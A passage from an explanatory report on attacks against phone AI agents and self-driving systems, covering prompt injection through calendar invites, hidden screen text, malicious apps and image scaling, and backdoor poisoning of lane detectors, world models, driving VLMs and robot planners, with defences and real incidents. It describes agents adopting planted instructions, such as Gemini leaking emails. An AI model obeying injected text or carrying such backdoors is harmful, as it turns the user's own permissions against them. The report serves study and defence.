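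Planted text can affect an agent even when the attack's success rate is zero. With Mobile-Use and Qwen3.6, the calendar attack never succeeded, but the agent adopted the planted instruction in three of five runs and took at least one step towards it in two. If that first step were sending a message, it would do harm even though the full attack failed.

Giving the agent screenshots as well as the accessibility tree had an inconsistent effect, although screenshots could help it notice that some text in the tree isn't visible on screen. In MobileRun's planning mode, screenshots reduced Gemma 4's average from 89% to 62%, but in its direct mode the average rose from 85% to 90%. With the hidden element, Gemma 4 followed the attacker in every MobileRun test that included screenshots.

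### What an installed app adds

An adversary who gets an app onto the phone can do more than plant text for the agent to read. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks by a malicious app on five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. These agents run on a computer and control the phone through Android's debugging interface, which the phone's owner has to enable. The researchers used a Google Pixel 4 and a Motorola Moto G100, neither rooted (modified to give apps full control), and ran each attack 20 times per agent.

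| Attack | Permission the app needs | Agents affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text over the whole screen | Drawing over other apps | 5 of 5 | Models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 runs |
| Text behind the rounded corners | Drawing over other apps | 5 of 5 | All agents read it |
| Fake login page | Accessibility service | 5 of 5 | Password entered in 20 of 20 |
| Altered screenshot file | Shared storage | 4 of 5 | 19 or 20 of 20 |
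| Intercepting text the agent sends to the phone | None | 3 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Reading text as the agent types it | Accessibility service | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Running a command on the connected computer | Depends on how the text gets in | 4 of 5 | 20 of 20 |

The corner attack works because a screenshot is rectangular while the display is not. For a corner of radius R, the hidden strip at a distance y from the edge has the width:

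w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)

On the Pixel 4, R is 132 pixels, so the strip is about 77 pixels wide at 12 pixels from the edge. That is enough room for a short command in small print, which the agent receives but the owner can't see.

The figures for the faint text and the corners count only how often a model recognised the text. Zhang and colleagues tested faint text with a neutral sentence that contained no instruction, so their results don't measure how often an agent would obey one. The content studies suggest that agents would often obey a planted instruction once they had read it.

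Four of the agents save each screenshot as a file on the phone and then copy it to the computer. A malicious app can change the image in the 50 to 500 milliseconds between those steps. MobA sends the image straight to the computer without saving it, so the attack had no file to alter.

The researchers combined several attacks on AppAgent while it was sending a WeChat message for its owner. Faint text made the agent wait, which gave the malicious app more time, and the app then planted text in the next screenshot. The agent copied that text into a command, and the computer executed part of it. The command was harmless, but the attack showed that an ordinary phone app could reach the computer through the agent.

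These results apply to fewer people than the content attacks, because the owner must install the malicious app, grant it most of the permissions in the table and use an agent that depends on the debugging interface. An app with accessibility access can also read what the owner types, even if the phone has no agent. The researchers didn't test assistants built into the phone, which use other connections.

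Zhang and colleagues also describe an attack that doesn't require installing an app. An attacker could hide text in the colour values of a picture and send the picture through a messaging app, and the agent would capture it with the rest of the screen. Messaging services usually compress pictures, which may destroy the hidden text, so this attack needs to be tested separately.

### Cases in assistants that people use

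The clearest case on a shipped assistant is an attack on Google's Gemini. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes planting instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The attack took effect only when the owner asked Gemini about upcoming events, emails or files. Gemini then read the planted text and could act on it with its own permissions. In tests on the researchers' own accounts, this opened the windows of an apartment, started a Zoom video call and leaked emails through the browser.

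They demonstrated 14 such scenarios across Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, and reported them to Google on 22 February 2025. In a June statement, Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that detect injected instructions. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had shared videos of all 14.

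Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, and estimated that mitigations could lower the risk to between very low and medium. These ratings score likelihood and damage, and don't measure how often attacks still work. Android Authority reported that Miggo, a security company, later manipulated Gemini through another calendar invitation despite those changes. Google then added further protections.

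Pictures offer another way in. Many AI systems shrink a large image before the model receives it, and each pixel of the smaller image is a weighted average of several original pixels:

p = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ

The weights are unequal, so an attacker can alter mainly the pixels that count most. The full-size picture looks innocent, but shrinking it reveals readable text. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several products, including Google Assistant on an Android phone, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). Its most serious result, the theft of calendar data, came from a command-line tool for computers that was set to approve actions automatically. The phone result shows only that hidden text could reach the model, so it is much weaker evidence of harm. The post recommends defences but mentions no fix by Google.

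On Apple devices, the reported attack targeted the on-device language model, which other companies' apps can use. RSAC, which runs the RSA security conference, considered an app that passes outside material such as emails to this model. Its researchers combined adversarial prompts with unusual text characters and succeeded in 76 of 100 tests, according to AppleInsider's *On-device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques*. They informed Apple on 15 October 2025. Fox News, citing RSAC, reports that Apple strengthened the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The tests predate the release of Siri AI and did not measure how well it resists text planted on the screen.

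ByteDance's Doubao phone, the target of the sound attack described earlier, went on sale in December 2025. Its assistant has elevated permissions, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). Positive Technologies' *AI‑powered smartphone* warns that an attacker could inject instructions through the assistant's screenshots, but describes this as a risk, not an observed attack. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* reported that WeChat logged users out and two banking apps asked them to disable the assistant. WeChat denied taking deliberate action. ByteDance then restricted the assistant's use in finance, rewards and gaming, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). The restriction limits what an injected instruction could do in those areas, but doesn't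 help the model recognise one.

### Do outsiders control a phone's inputs?

These cases seem to contradict the July 2026 survey of on-device AI by Huang and colleagues, who call control over a model's inputs "a strong and less practical assumption" because users normally decide what the phone captures. They think an attacker who extracts or alters the stored model is often more realistic, since anyone can install the app on their own phone and examine it.

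This is reasonable for the systems they mainly describe. One of their examples is an app that checks a photo of the user's skin for signs of cancer. The user takes one picture and the model gives one answer, with no input from anyone else, so an attacker would have to alter the skin, the photo or the app to mislead the model.

An agent's owner chooses only its task, and strangers may have written the text on the next screen. Chen and colleagues' attacker can supply that text without breaking into anything. The survey's assumption fails here even if the model runs entirely on the phone, as the Apple case shows, because the agent can still read material that someone else wrote.

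The agent studies can overstate an outsider's control too. Their researchers knew which task the agent would perform and put the text exactly where it would look, while a real attacker has to guess. An attacker who sends an invitation to a Gemini user needs that person to ask about the calendar, which is likely sooner or later, but text planted in a review of one bakery may sit for a long time before a suitable agent reads it. Attackers can compensate by publishing the text widely, which costs little.

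Some cases fall in between. An owner who gives an assistant a picture has chosen the input, as the survey assumes, but may have received it from someone else and can't see what the picture will contain once it is shrunk.

### Defences and what they cost

Permissions mainly protect against malicious apps. An owner who refuses to let a flashlight app draw over other apps or use the accessibility service blocks four of the seven attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested. Agent developers can close other gaps by changing how their agents transfer and encode data. MobA transfers screenshots directly, which stopped one attack, and Open-AutoGLM encodes text in a way that prevented the text from running as a command on the computer. Neither change requires the agent to ask its owner for anything. But none of these measures protects against planted content, because an email needs no permission from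 the phone.

Confirmation prompts work against both, provided that they appear. Zhang and colleagues point out that they may not appear if the model decides when to show them, because a false screen can make a payment look like a routine step. The phone should therefore require confirmation for certain actions, such as payments, regardless of the model's output. The prompt also has to show the real recipient and amount, taken from the action itself. However, an agent that asks about every tap saves no time and teaches people to approve without reading. Neither this study nor *Not an A11y* measured how many attacks such prompts would stop.

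Deivasigamani and colleagues propose recording where each piece of text came from and checking any move to another app against the original request, but they haven't tested this. If an agent opened the settings while summarising a grocery list, the check would raise an alarm. It would probably have caught most of their own attacks, nearly all of which tried to make the agent switch apps, but it wouldn't catch an instruction to send a false reply within the messaging app already in use.

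Changing the model had the largest measured effect in the study. In Mobile-Use, replacing Gemma 4 with Qwen3.6 reduced the average attack success rate from 75% to 15%, though attacks through web pages still succeeded in four of five runs. The study measured only the attacks, so it doesn't show whether the change made the agent worse at ordinary tasks.

A stricter approach uses software outside the model to keep data separate from instructions. In a system called CaMeL, the owner's request determines the steps, and a separate program carries them out and enforces rules about how each piece of data may be used. In the bakery example, the steps would be to open the page, read the closing time and report it. A review could still supply a wrong time, but it couldn't add a step that sends a message.

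McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test for agents that use software tools, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The protection thus cost about one in twelve of the tasks that the agent could otherwise do. It also left some indirect ways for information to leak. (McHugh and colleagues work for Preamble, which develops defences of its own, but CaMeL isn't one of them.)

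The drawback could be greater on a phone, because AgentDojo's tools have fixed functions while an app's screen can change at any time. An agent that operates apps by tapping must often read the current screen before it can choose its next step, and that screen may contain the attacker's text. An assistant that uses tools built into the apps, as Siri does, should be easier to protect in this way, although it can do less in apps whose makers haven't provided such tools.

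## Can training data be poisoned through the same inputs?

A planted review misleads a phone agent only while the agent is reading it. A text, picture or driving video that ends up in a training set can change the model in every phone or car that runs it. Researchers have often shown that a small share of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, but in most studies they put the examples in the training set themselves, so they have rarely shown how an outsider would get them into a maker's training set.

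### How a backdoor gets into a model

During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels in the training set as closely as possible. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to a few examples and gives them a label of their choice, as with the stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits. The developer, who doesn't know about the change, trains on everything and so solves this problem:

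minimise over θ: Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x + t), y*)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and L measures how far the model's answer f is from the label. The first sum covers the clean examples x with their correct labels y. The second sum covers the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger t and have the attacker's label y*. The total is small only if the model answers correctly without the trigger and gives the attacker's answer with it.

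The developer thus installs the backdoor by training on the poisoned data, and a test on clean examples won't reveal it. To activate it later, the attacker only has to put the trigger in front of the sensor. A rare trigger works better, because clean examples containing it would train the model to ignore it.

### Two traffic cones and a false lane

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and the other lying next to it, in the adjacent lane and close to the lane boundary. The researchers found no such arrangement in common driving datasets.

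They inserted the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%) and redrew a lane boundary in each so that it led into the neighbouring lane. They trained four lane-detection models on this set. The table shows how far the detected direction of travel was from the correct one, averaged over 50 test images with cones.

| Model | No poisoned images | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images | Average of all five poisoned versions |
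|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° | 24.0° |

Twenty images were enough for most of the effect. The poisoned models were about as accurate as before on images without cones. The angles in one example image were larger, at 31 to 39 degrees. All of these angles come from the camera image, so a car wouldn't necessarily turn by the same amount.

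The team also tried the attack on a Baidu Apollo research car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and drove into roadside trees. These runs were individual demonstrations, but they show that real cones can activate the backdoor.

An inspector could notice a redrawn lane boundary, so Han and colleagues also hid the poison behind correct labels. They used the same weakness that later revealed hidden text to AI assistants, namely that shrinking an image can change what it shows. They took a correctly labelled photograph of a right-hand bend and altered its pixels so that the shrunken version showed a left-hand bend with the two cones. The inspector sees an ordinary photograph with the right label, but the model trains on a left-hand bend labelled as a right-hand one. The altered image s* minimises

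‖s* − s₀‖ + ‖scale(s*) − s₁‖

where s₀ is the original photograph and s₁ is the small picture the attacker wants the model to receive. The first term keeps the change invisible, and the second makes the shrunken image match.

This version turned the detected direction by 21 to 35 degrees on average, depending on the model and the direction of the bend. The attacker has to know how the developer shrinks images, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane-detection models the researchers examined used one of two common methods, so an attacker could prepare images for both.

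### Triggers that move

A trigger can be the way a nearby car moves rather than an object. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) slightly altered such a car's recorded path, within the limits of what a real car can do, and gave it a false future path. They also bent the lanes on the stored map so the false path looked reasonable.

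With 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger increased the error in the predicted end position by more than a metre in 80% to 93% of cases. The attacker needed access to the training data but no knowledge of the model. To activate the trigger on the road, they would only have to drive near the target car in a particular way, but the study used recorded data and did not test this on the road.

In the worst combination of models, the attack also made about a quarter of ordinary predictions worse by half a metre or more, which a developer would probably have noticed and investigated.

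*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts how the scene in front of a car will continue so that a second model can plan the car's path. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. The researchers edited the rider into four video frames and left the next four, which the model had to predict, unedited. The model thus learned that this rider soon disappears, even though those four frames were genuine recordings with nothing mislabelled.

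The table gives the results for clips in which the rider was visible in all four opening frames. A path counted as unsafe if the car kept going when it should have slowed or stopped.

| Poisoned share | Rider erased from the prediction | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The researchers didn't poison the planning model, so the false prediction alone misled it. The poisoned versions even scored slightly better than the clean one on measures of ordinary video quality and path planning.

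The backdoor was less precise than designed. A rider in blue also disappeared in 34.2% of tests, and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%. Safety testers might therefore notice a problem when they test with ordinary cyclists.

The study used only one open-source system, with a front camera and no other sensors, and the planned paths didn't affect what the camera recorded next. An audit table lists only 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% version, so the percentages may rest on few examples.

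### Is a trigger in one kind of input enough?

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined two triggers. They used an image generator to add graffiti to buildings in driving scenes, and they translated the model's question from English into another language, such as Chinese. They attacked DriveVLM, which answers questions about images from six cameras. They counted the attack as successful if the answer contained a preset text, and did not measure its effect on driving.

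The researchers also trained versions with only one of the triggers. The averages in the table cover poisoned shares of 2.5%, 5% and 10%.

| Trigger | Smaller model, average | Smaller model, 10% poisoned | Larger model, average | Larger model, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30.0% | 65% | 11.7% | 20% |
| Second language only | 85.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Both | 86.7% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |

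The second language was enough on its own. Adding the graffiti raised the success rate only a little on the smaller model and not at all on the larger one. All the individual success rates are multiples of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 test cases, so small differences mean little. The paper's abstract gives a 90% success rate when 10% of the data is poisoned, but in the results 90% is the larger model's average over all three poisoned shares.

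The language trigger is also harder for a stranger to use, because the passenger or the car's software chooses the language of the question. A person at the roadside can paint a wall, but the painted wall was the weak part of the trigger.

Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the backdoor improves ordinary performance and would therefore escape routine monitoring. Several measures of answer quality rose, but two of the seven fell at every share of poisoned data tested, on both models.

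This experiment combined images and text, and a car's cameras and lidar may behave differently. Earlier, a simplified fusion rule gave a cyclist the score 0.8 · lidar + 0.2 · camera, with 0.5 as the threshold for reporting her. Poisoned training could add a term to such a rule:

score = 0.8 · lidar + 0.2 · camera − 1 · trigger

If the camera and lidar both detect a person with a confidence of 0.9, the combined score is 0.9. When the trigger is in the camera's view, the score drops to −0.1 and the car ignores the person, even though the lidar data are genuine and clear. An attacker who deceives one sensor on the road has to outweigh the others, but poisoned data can train a fused model to disregard them.

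*BadFusion* (2024) tested this kind of poisoning on models that detect objects from combined camera and lidar data, placing the trigger only in the camera image. Ordinary image triggers tended to lose their effect when the model converted the image into three dimensions, so the researchers designed one that survived the conversion. Their attack was considerably more successful than earlier camera-only ones. A trigger in one sensor's data can therefore be enough to attack a model that combines both, although fusion makes the trigger harder to design.

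Late fusion should offer more protection. If the camera and lidar models are trained separately, a camera trigger can corrupt only the camera model's decision. This protection weakens if one contractor labels the data for both sensors and the trigger is an object that both can detect, such as a pair of cones.

### Backdoors in robots

Many robots combine a fixed, general language model with a small set of extra parameters trained for the robot's tasks. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) poisoned only these extra parameters. A rare word in the robot's written task then triggered a plan that included harmful steps. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of tests on seven language models. In a laboratory, a real robot arm following one such plan cut a toy hand with a toy knife.

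The researchers also planted up to 20 triggers in one model. When they chose the trigger words by hand, other unfamiliar words in the same position also set off the harmful plan, in 40.3% of cases with 20 triggers and 71.6% with ten. Using a search to find trigger words with a common pattern reduced these rates to 1.6% and 2.5%. An attacker with several triggers can switch between them, which makes the link between trigger and plan harder to discover.

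The attack requires considerable access. The attacker has to supply the robot's training data or take part in the training, and someone later has to include the trigger word in the robot's task. The study did not test triggers in images or sensor data.

*BadVLA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor in vision-language-action models, which have no written plan to inspect. The researchers report attack success rates near 100% with little loss on ordinary tasks. But their attacker controls the training process, as a company hired to train the model might, so the result doesn't show that contributing a few poisoned recordings would have the same effect.

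### How many examples an attacker has to place

Poisoning 5% of a large dataset requires many poisoned samples. Argoverse, one of the datasets in the study of predicted paths, has about 206,000 training sequences, and 5% of them is more than 10,000. BadDreamer's 5% version used about 1,700 poisoned clips in each pass through the data. If the attacker always needed the same share, a carmaker with millions of clips would be a far harder target.

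Research on language models suggests that the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. Whether the same holds for driving video is an open question, and carmakers' exposure depends heavily on the answer.

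The attacker also has to get the poisoned examples past the developer's checks. The driving and robot studies measured what happens once the examples are in the training set, but not how many of them such checks would have removed.

### Labelling firms and customers' cars

Developers of self-driving cars commonly pay outside firms to label their images. Han and colleagues assume that a dishonest data or labelling firm, which has supply access, carries out their attack. A worker who can change labels but not images is more limited, because the trigger must already be in the training images. The worker could choose a common object as the trigger, but honest colleagues would label other pictures of it correctly.

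Spot checks work quite well against redrawn labels. Suppose a second person checks a random 5% of the images. The chance of missing every poisoned image is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, if there are 100 of them, and about 36% if there are only 20. The inspector may still mistake a poisoned label for an honest error, and wouldn't catch poison that appears only after the image is shrunk.

Some carmakers also collect short camera clips from customers' cars. An owner can stage a scene in front of the camera, such as a pair of cones, but this does no harm if the maker later labels the scene correctly. But when a model learns to drive by imitating people, the driver's steering serves as the label. Owners who swerved every time they passed a certain sign would therefore supply both the trigger and the wrong label.

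That attack is only a possibility, since it would take many cooperating owners or a model that learns from very few examples. The maker might also discard clips of odd driving, though carmakers publish little about how they filter them. Clips like BadDreamer's would be even harder to contribute from a customer's car, because a real rider doesn't vanish between two frames. The attacker would have to edit the recording, which takes software access to the car or a position at a data supplier.

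### Crowd-sourced maps and traffic data

In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 phones through nearly empty streets. Google Maps classified the slow-moving phones as cars in a traffic jam and marked the streets red. Google replied that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet identify handcarts.

Weckert's demonstration used false input, but no one has shown that it poisoned any training data. The jam on the map ended when the cart left. If a service stored the speeds the phones reported and trained a traffic model on them, the same phones would be a way to poison its training data, but Weckert didn't test that.

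Weckert's 99 phones were real and reported their true positions, so a check for forged positions would not have helped. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2016) showed that an attacker without phones could use software to imitate devices on the navigation service Waze, report false congestion and divert drivers. The researchers proposed that devices confirm one another's presence when they meet. A simulated device can't easily obtain this confirmation, but Weckert's phones could have confirmed one another's presence.

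Companies that maintain maps for self-driving cars can require several vehicles to report a change before accepting it. This works best on busy roads. Honest reports would probably outnumber ninety-nine false ones on a motorway, but the false ones could be the majority for days on a quiet residential street. An attacker who places a false sign could also get honest cars to report it, because every passing car would see it.

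### Public datasets

Developers often train on datasets that others have published. Some very large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and put new pictures at those addresses. They calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

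This is unusually good evidence about access because the researchers examined real datasets, though they didn't poison anyone's model. If a fingerprint of each file were published with the list, checking it would reveal a replaced picture, but the check would also reject harmless changes such as a new image size.

A driving dataset such as nuScenes, which BadDreamer used, is less exposed to this trick because its makers recorded it and distribute the files themselves. An attacker would have to alter a copy or a dataset derived from it. Robot datasets often have more contributors. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), for example, pools recordings of 22 kinds of robot from 21 institutions. One dishonest contributor could affect every model trained on the pool, though this is an inference from how the pool works.

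### Training spread across phones

In federated learning, phones train a shared model without uploading the owner's data. Each phone trains on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the parameters. The server averages the changes from n phones:

w_new = w + (1/n) · Σ uᵢ

Here w stands for the shared parameters and uᵢ is the change from phone i. The training data stay on the phones, so nobody can inspect them. An attacker can train a backdoored model on their own phone and multiply the change by n so that it survives the averaging. With 100 phones in a round, a change multiplied by 100 would replace the shared model almost completely. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020) showed in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* that one participant could plant a working backdoor this way in a single round.

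If the server limits the size of each change, the attacker's influence shrinks to about one part in 100, and they need many phones or many rounds. Some systems encrypt the individual changes to protect the owners' privacy, so the server learns only their sum. This makes it harder to check each change for suspicious patterns. The 2020 study used image and text models, so it doesn't show that an attacker could do the same to a current phone assistant.

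### Changing the model on the phone

An attacker can also alter a finished model, without poisoning any data. The survey by Huang and colleagues, which rates this as often more practical than controlling a model's input, describes several methods:

- DeepPayload adds a branch to the model that looks for a trigger and changes the answer when it finds one. It needs no retraining.
- A backdoor in the original model can stay inactive until the developer compresses the model for phones. Rounding the parameters then activates it, so a test of the uncompressed model finds nothing.
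- TYPHON rewrites selected parameters directly, which can make the model less accurate or plant a backdoor while ordinary inputs still produce normal answers.

That rating applies to an attacker's own phone, where changing the model harms nobody else. To reach other people, the attacker must persuade them to install an altered app, break into the update process or gain control of their phones, which takes software or supply access. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that local access to a model doesn't by itself make an attack feasible. They also consider repackaged apps an impractical and detectable way to attack systems already in use.

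Data poisoning can also make a phone use more power and respond more slowly while the model remains accurate. The survey describes an attack that poisons training examples so that the model does more computation for each input. The effect depends on the phone's processor, because some chips do as much work on simple inputs as on complex ones.

Obscuring the model file makes tampering harder, but researchers have found weaknesses in one tool that does this. A watermark helps a developer prove ownership of a stolen model but doesn't stop anyone from changing it. Checking a digital signature before loading the model would reveal a changed file, unless the attacker can also change the program that checks it.

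### Checking the data, the model and the plan

The most direct defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. For the lane attack, developers can inspect the shrunken images that the model will receive. Han and colleagues also suggest randomly cropping or rotating each image before shrinking it, which may disturb the hidden picture. They didn't test either idea. They tried a filter meant to remove hidden pictures, but the cones were still visible afterwards.

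A developer can also limit how much any unusual example changes the model during training. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested this by capping such changes and adding random noise. The attack's success rate fell from 91.1% to 88.5% on one model and from 78.6% to 74.0% on another, but ordinary accuracy fell about as much, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

Other methods look for a backdoor in the finished model. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that pushes images towards one label, and an unusually effective pattern suggests a trigger. STRIP blends a suspicious image with others and checks whether the output stays the same. Both need a model that picks from a list of labels, so Han and colleagues couldn't apply them to lane detection, where the output is a set of points. They instead tested a method that removes rarely active parts of the network. The backdoor still worked after they removed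 a few parts, and removing more also damaged ordinary lane detection.

Some backdoor detectors for language models look for words that are unusually strongly linked to one fixed output. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that spreading the backdoor over many triggers weakens that signal, but they leave tests of possible defences to future work.

A robot can also check the model's plan before acting on it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge. It first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. For each step, the judge receives the action, the current state of the room and the steps already taken. If the judge classifies the action as malicious, the robot stops. Otherwise, another query updates the state of the room, and the judge checks the next step.

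This record matters because each step can look harmless on its own. In one example, a robot pours detergent into a drinking glass, puts the bottle away and later empties the glass into a coffee maker. The judge can recognise the danger only if the record still shows that the glass contains detergent.

To test the method, the researchers inserted 91 kinds of harmful behaviour into 750 ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. A simpler version of the method gives the judge the whole plan at once. With each of the six language models tested, at least 90% of this version's alarms were correct, but three of the models missed many more harmful plans than the others.

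PROTEA doesn't find or remove backdoors. It was tested on plans with harmful steps that the researchers had designed, not on the output of a backdoored planner such as MuTRAP's, although the two teams share several members. The judge also has to be free of backdoors. Each safe step takes two queries, so a plan with 20 safe steps takes 40, which is acceptable for making coffee but far too slow for steering a car. The method also needs a written plan, which a vision-language-action model doesn't produce.

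Provenance records store the source of each training example and a fingerprint of its file, so a developer can detect whether someone has replaced the file. They can't prove that the supplier was honest or that the scene wasn't staged. But if someone finds a backdoor, the developer can use the records to find everything else from the same supplier, remove it and retrain the model.

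## What has happened to products in use, and what must their makers do?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, on their own equipment or with permission. Outside their tests, people have interfered with several of the same channels, usually with cruder methods and often without trying to affect the AI.

### Cones, thieves and fraudulent texts

In July 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco. A car with a cone on its hood stopped and waited until someone removed the cone. The group published videos, and Waymo called the action vandalism. The activists used a real object rather than forged data to exploit the cars' cautious behavior, which required physical contact with the car but no technical skill.

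A person can stop a self-driving car without a cone by standing in front of it. In September 2024, a passenger in San Francisco filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and asked for her phone number while the car did not move. Her video is the main evidence, but it is enough for such a simple event.

Car thieves have sent false messages through a vehicle's internal network. In July 2022, thieves took a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a security researcher in London. Ken Tindell, who investigated the theft with him, described the method in *CAN Injection* (2023). A device connected to the car's wiring sends a message that a valid key is present, and the car unlocks. Tabor and Tindell bought and analysed such a device, so the method is well documented, but they inferred its use on Tabor's car from the damage and the car's fault records. The false message was unrelated to driving,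 but the theft shows that criminals will attack a car's internal network for profit.

Criminals also attack phones through text messages. In June 2025, a London court sentenced a student to more than a year in prison for driving around the city with a transmitter that sent fraudulent texts to nearby phones. Such texts bypass the mobile network's spam filters. The student was targeting people, but a phone agent that reads messages would receive the texts too.

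Indirect prompt injection has also been used outside the laboratory. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers from 14 institutions that contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. The case didn't involve phones, and Nikkei didn't establish how many reviewers' models followed the instructions.

### Satellite interference and its bystanders

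The best-confirmed case of satellite interference dates from April 2024, when the Israeli military acknowledged that it was disrupting satellite positioning while Israel expected an attack from Iran. The military wanted to mislead missiles and drones, but phones in Tel Aviv also showed their location as Beirut, more than 200 kilometres away, which disrupted navigation and taxi apps.

The Moscow Times described a similar effect near the Kremlin in October 2016, when many users' phones showed them at an airport about 30 kilometres away. The reports didn't prove who was transmitting.

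The cause is even less certain in a case from the Geneva Motor Show in March 2019. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, reported that cars from several makers showed their position as Buckingham, England, and the year as 2036. A signal simulator in the hall would explain this, but nobody has publicly confirmed that there was one.

One person can jam satellite signals. In 2012, US investigators traced interference at Newark airport to a jammer in a company truck. The driver wanted to hide his movements from his employer, but the jammer also disturbed a satellite-based landing system. In 2013, the Federal Communications Commission proposed a fine of about $32,000.

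These reports show that ordinary phones and cars receive false satellite signals or lose the real ones, usually as a side effect of something done for another purpose. None of the reports describes a self-driving car leaving its lane.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober published *Can You Fool a Self-Driving Car?* In the video, a Tesla Model Y using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove at about 40 mph through a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it, while a second car equipped with lidar stopped.

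The video is weak evidence about Tesla's current software. Rober used Autopilot, not the more advanced Full Self-Driving, and viewers noticed that Autopilot seemed to switch off just before the impact. Luminar, a lidar maker, supplied the second car. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. An older Model Y didn't react to his wall, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware stopped.

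Together, the videos suggest that a painted surface can fool some camera-only cars and that newer hardware or software can help. The cars differed in both hardware and software, so the videos can't show which one accounts for any improvement, and each result comes from very few runs.

### What the lack of reports can prove

None of these events was a crash caused by a forged sensor signal. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021) described attacks on the AI in cars as limited to theory and controlled experiments, but warned that more automated cars on the road could quickly change this. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU governments and agencies, cites recorded incidents as proof that attackers can hack connected cars in various ways. Its summary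 mentions full remote takeovers and data leaks, but no crashes from forged sensor signals.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried an attack. A laser or projected pattern leaves nothing behind, and the error it causes can look ordinary. In May 2024, for example, an empty Waymo hit a telephone pole in Phoenix. Waymo traced the crash to software that had rated the pole as unlikely to cause damage, and recalled 672 vehicles. Without the car's data, an outsider could hardly have told this crash from one caused by an attack that hid the pole.

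Investigators depend on companies to hand over that data. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company left the dragging out of its first report to the federal regulator and later admitted to filing a false report.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2026 it sought to renew this requirement with less work for companies and more focus on safety-critical information. A car that brakes for a false object and hits nothing doesn't produce a crash report, although the lidar tests suggest that this is one of the easier failures for an attacker to cause.

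Suppose one attack in 50 (an invented figure) is recognised and made public. The chance that none becomes public would be about 67% for 20 attacks (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), but less than 2% for 200. A lack of public reports is therefore stronger evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. Attackers who want attention, like the activists with the cones, would also publish their own videos.

### What carmakers must do under UN Regulation 155

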